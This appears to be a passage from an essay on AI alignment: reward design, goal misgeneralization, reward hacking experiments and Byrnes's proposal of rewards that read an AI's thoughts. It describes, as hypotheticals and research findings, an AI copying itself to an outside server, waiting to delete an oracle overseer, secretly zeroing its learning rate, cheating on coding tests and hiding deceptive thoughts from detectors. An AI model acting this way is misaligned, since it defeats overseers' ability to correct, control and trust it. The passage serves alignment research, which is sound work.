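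Byrnes replied that the value of an action depends on what the AI does next. If it begins a sentence with "The", nobody can tell whether that was a good start without knowing the rest. He then described two ways the AI might choose its later actions. It could take reversible actions aimlessly and undo each one the oracle objected to. That would work, but only because the AI would no longer be making plans that it could misjudge. Alternatively, the AI could make its own plans while the oracle predicted its behaviour as well as possible without reading its mind. An AI with bad motives could then behave harmlessly until it had a chance to delete the oracle.

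The kind of AI he has in mind chooses plans with its learned value function. Suppose copying itself to an outside server deserves a reward of −1,000, and the reward code would output exactly that. The AI has never tried anything similar, and its value function estimates +5 for copying itself and +3 for doing its assigned work. So it copies itself, and the copy is out of reach by the time the −1,000 arrives.

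The oracle could prevent this if the AI had to submit every complete plan before acting. But the oracle would then be part of the AI's decision-making, whereas an ordinary reward arrives only after the AI has acted.

Byrnes thinks the clearest examples of such a gap come from people. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), he describes someone who refuses an addictive drug because of their learned values, although their brain's reward system would respond strongly to it. Some people with an alcohol addiction take disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, and so change their future rewards to match what they value now.

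A perfect reward can also require too many resources to use at every step of training. *Reward model hacking as a challenge for reward learning* points out that designers would then fall back on a reward model that requires fewer resources but makes mistakes the AI could exploit.

### How learned values generalise

Towards_Keeperhood objected that Byrnes's definition makes the problem sound like finding a good enough reward and getting the AI to internalise it. They would rather ask how to make an AI's values generalise from the reward in the way its designers want. They expect this to be hard because the human brain has particular machinery that makes people's values generalise in similar ways, and the values of an AI with a different design probably wouldn't generalise that way. It might help to aim for an AI that wants to fulfil people's extrapolated volition, since it could learn the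 details by observing people.

Byrnes calls the failure "goal misgeneralization" and doesn't dispute that it is a hard problem. Recent experiments show that a model can learn the wrong rule even when every reward is correct. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), researchers trained a language model on questions whose correct answer was always option A. The model learned to choose the answer by its position, and its choices also shifted on kinds of questions it hadn't been trained on. Its written reasoning diverged from its chosen answer as well. The researchers set this up deliberately, so the experiment doesn't measure how often the failure happens by accident.

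The wrong rule can be harder to detect than this. Friedl and colleagues mention an AI trained on faultless labels to judge whether computer code is correct. Like the SmartVault's reporter, it may instead learn to predict what a person would answer, and the two rules would give different results only on code that fools people.

Designers can sometimes remove the ambiguity by choosing different training situations. Suppose a delivery robot trains in 1,000 buildings, and in 999 of them the parcel desk is next to the entrance. A robot that always goes to the entrance succeeds 99.9% of the time, so ordinary training does little to correct it. In the remaining building it scores 0 and the best policy scores 1, so its regret, the difference between the two scores, is 1. A program that selects high-regret situations will therefore keep sending the robot to that building. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization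 via Minimax Regret* (2025) finds that this kind of training helps prevent goal misgeneralization.

The choice of regret matters because a program that looked for the lowest score instead might keep choosing a building where the desk is locked and every robot scores 0, which would teach the robot nothing. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* shows that training for the lowest expected score can fail when even the best policy does poorly in some situations. Both methods need a training situation where the two goals lead to different behaviour, and a correct reward for that situation. Designers can build a simulator with an unusual parcel desk much more easily than one that establishes whether an upload is conscious.

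Other researchers are trying to predict how an AI will generalise. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents learned to pursue one object, such as a plus sign, or two different objects in successive stages of training. The researchers then put two objects in the same environment and recorded which one each agent preferred. They had to measure this because rewards for reaching each object separately don't determine which is better when both are present. They write that the field still lacks a predictive understanding of how such behaviour arises.

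### Reward as a chisel

Turner thinks it was a mistake to expect the reward to express the goal. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he describes reward as shaping an AI's cognition. When an AI receives a reward for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens the calculations that led to this, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. It doesn't automatically create thoughts about reward, just as we wouldn't expect an AI trained in a room with blue walls to put rubbish away for the sake of the walls.

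In his later essay, *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, Turner compares reward to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue. A trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may start by giving it a treat for lifting its front paws, which is only a step toward the goal. On this view, the assistant doesn't need a reward for uploading if its values already lead it to the right decision. Turner adds that late rewards may have no effect, since a superintelligent AI that didn't want to change could secretly set its learning rate to zero.

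He also argues that designers shouldn't *want* an AI to aim at its reward. An AI that cares about how many diamonds an evaluator expects from its plan has a reason to look for plans that fool the evaluator, while an AI that cares about diamonds themselves does not. He cites people as evidence that learning from reward can produce values about things other than reward. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends isn't trying to maximise his brain's reward signals, even if they helped form his loyalty. If the brain learns in roughly this way, the example shows that such values can arise, but not that engineers could choose which ones.

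*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* adds support for the idea that training strengthens whatever leads to a rewarded answer. In this 2025 experiment, researchers gave a language model instructions that encouraged it to cheat on coding tests, discarded the responses that cheated, and trained the model on the remaining 146 responses with those instructions removed. The model then cheated more often, even though it had trained only on honest answers. The reasoning before those answers probably explains the increase, since 32% of the responses stated an intention to pass the tests and 20% noted that one test was wrong. However, the dataset was small and most of the reasoning looked innocent, so it is uncertain exactly what the model learned.

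Turner's view has met several serious objections. He later restricted the 2022 essay to methods that adjust a policy directly, without a model of the environment. An agent that plans by searching for high reward does aim at reward. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target?* (2024), the writer Gwern argues that the same is true of a broad range of algorithms. Some algorithms also provably end up with a reward-maximising policy if they explore everything. Turner replies that a real agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself. This is a good reply for a robot, but a weaker one for an AI that trains in a simulator and can restart after every disaster.

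Language models present another difficulty, because they have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins. If a model thinks about how to get a high reward and succeeds, training can strengthen that thought. Turner has since accepted this and considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022. He still predicts that ordinary training alone won't produce an AI that reliably prefers getting reward without completing its task to completing the task without getting reward. He treats today's cheating on unit tests separately, since an AI can find an unintended solution without caring about the reward signal. Olli Järviniemi, who reviewed the essay favourably, counts the same cheating as an example of reward-seeking. The cheating alone can't settle their disagreement, because both motives would produce it.

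Finally, designers still need R* to decide what to reward, even if it doesn't appear in the training code. Byrnes argues that if a reward based on behaviour already tracks what the programmer wants, replacing it with one that sometimes rewards the opposite would seem only to make things worse. The dog is a partial exception, since the trainer rewards something other than standing. But she does so because she expects it to lead to standing, and she will judge the result by whether the dog stands.

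### Rewards that depend on the AI's thoughts

Nearly every reward function in the research literature depends only on what an AI does and what happens in the world. Byrnes calls these "behaviorist" rewards. He thinks they will eventually produce AIs that scheme, because a penalty for lying looks the same as a penalty for getting caught lying. He proposes studying rewards that also depend on what the AI is thinking.

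His model is human compassion. In *Reward Function Design*, he imagines that an all-powerful being offers his spouse a small bubble tea if he presses a button that vaporises a planet of happy aliens. He would never see the aliens, and nobody would ever know. He says he would still refuse, because the thought of their suffering triggers a negative reward in his brain. An AI with a behaviorist reward would lose no reward by pressing the button.

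The brain has no sensor for distant aliens, so Byrnes suggests how it could reward a thought about them. In simplified form, the mechanism has three parts:

1. Crude built-in detectors respond to faces, voices and other signs that a person is present.
2. While someone is present, these detectors train another one to recognise the patterns in the brain's own model of the world that go with people.
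3. When nobody is present, the trained detector stops learning but keeps working, so it also responds to thoughts about people who are far away.

If the detector kept learning when no one was present, it would stop responding to thoughts of absent friends, because those thoughts don't coincide with faces or voices. Byrnes calls the detector's generalisation to such thoughts "upstream" of the reward. It allows a real reward to arrive in a situation that no built-in rule covers. A detector like this might respond when the household assistant considers uploading its owner, and training could then use that response. But the response would depend on how closely the assistant's idea of an upload resembled its idea of a person, so it might not match what the designers want.

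The standard objection to training an AI against a detector of bad thoughts is that the AI may learn to have bad thoughts that the detector misses. Yudkowsky made this argument in 2022, and Byrnes agrees that it rules out the straightforward version of such training for language models. But Byrnes argues in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) that a more brain-like design could avoid the most obvious form of the problem. The AI would store its beliefs and desires separately. The detector would read the beliefs, which would change to make better predictions, and the reward would change only the desires. Training would then put no direct pressure on the beliefs to hide anything from the detector.

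Byrnes soon qualified this, because the AI might be able to deceive people in one way that sets off the detector and another that doesn't. If it happened to try the undetected way, the reward would make it more likely to do so again. He therefore claims only that this research direction isn't obviously doomed. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* also defends such research, but notes the worry that AI companies might adopt the methods and so ruin the tools they need to check whether an AI is scheming.

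If these rewards worked, they would change how we describe failures. Byrnes says the split between outer and inner alignment stops being useful once a reward depends on thoughts. The reward could then penalize an AI for doing the right thing for the wrong reason, so the AI's bad motive would count as a mistake in the reward. Ngo considers this a benefit because it turns an obscure failure into one that designers can more easily see and correct.

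On the trajectory reading, R* does not have to change, because the AI's calculations are already part of τ. Two trajectories can contain the same outward behaviour and differ in R* because the AI meant to help in one and was waiting for a chance to escape in the other. The reward used in training does change, because it can now differ between the two trajectories. On the human-feedback reading, the rater has more information, some of which may mislead her. If a detector reports no deceptive thoughts and she believes it, she will give the AI a high rating, even if it was deceiving her in a way the detector had never learned to recognise.
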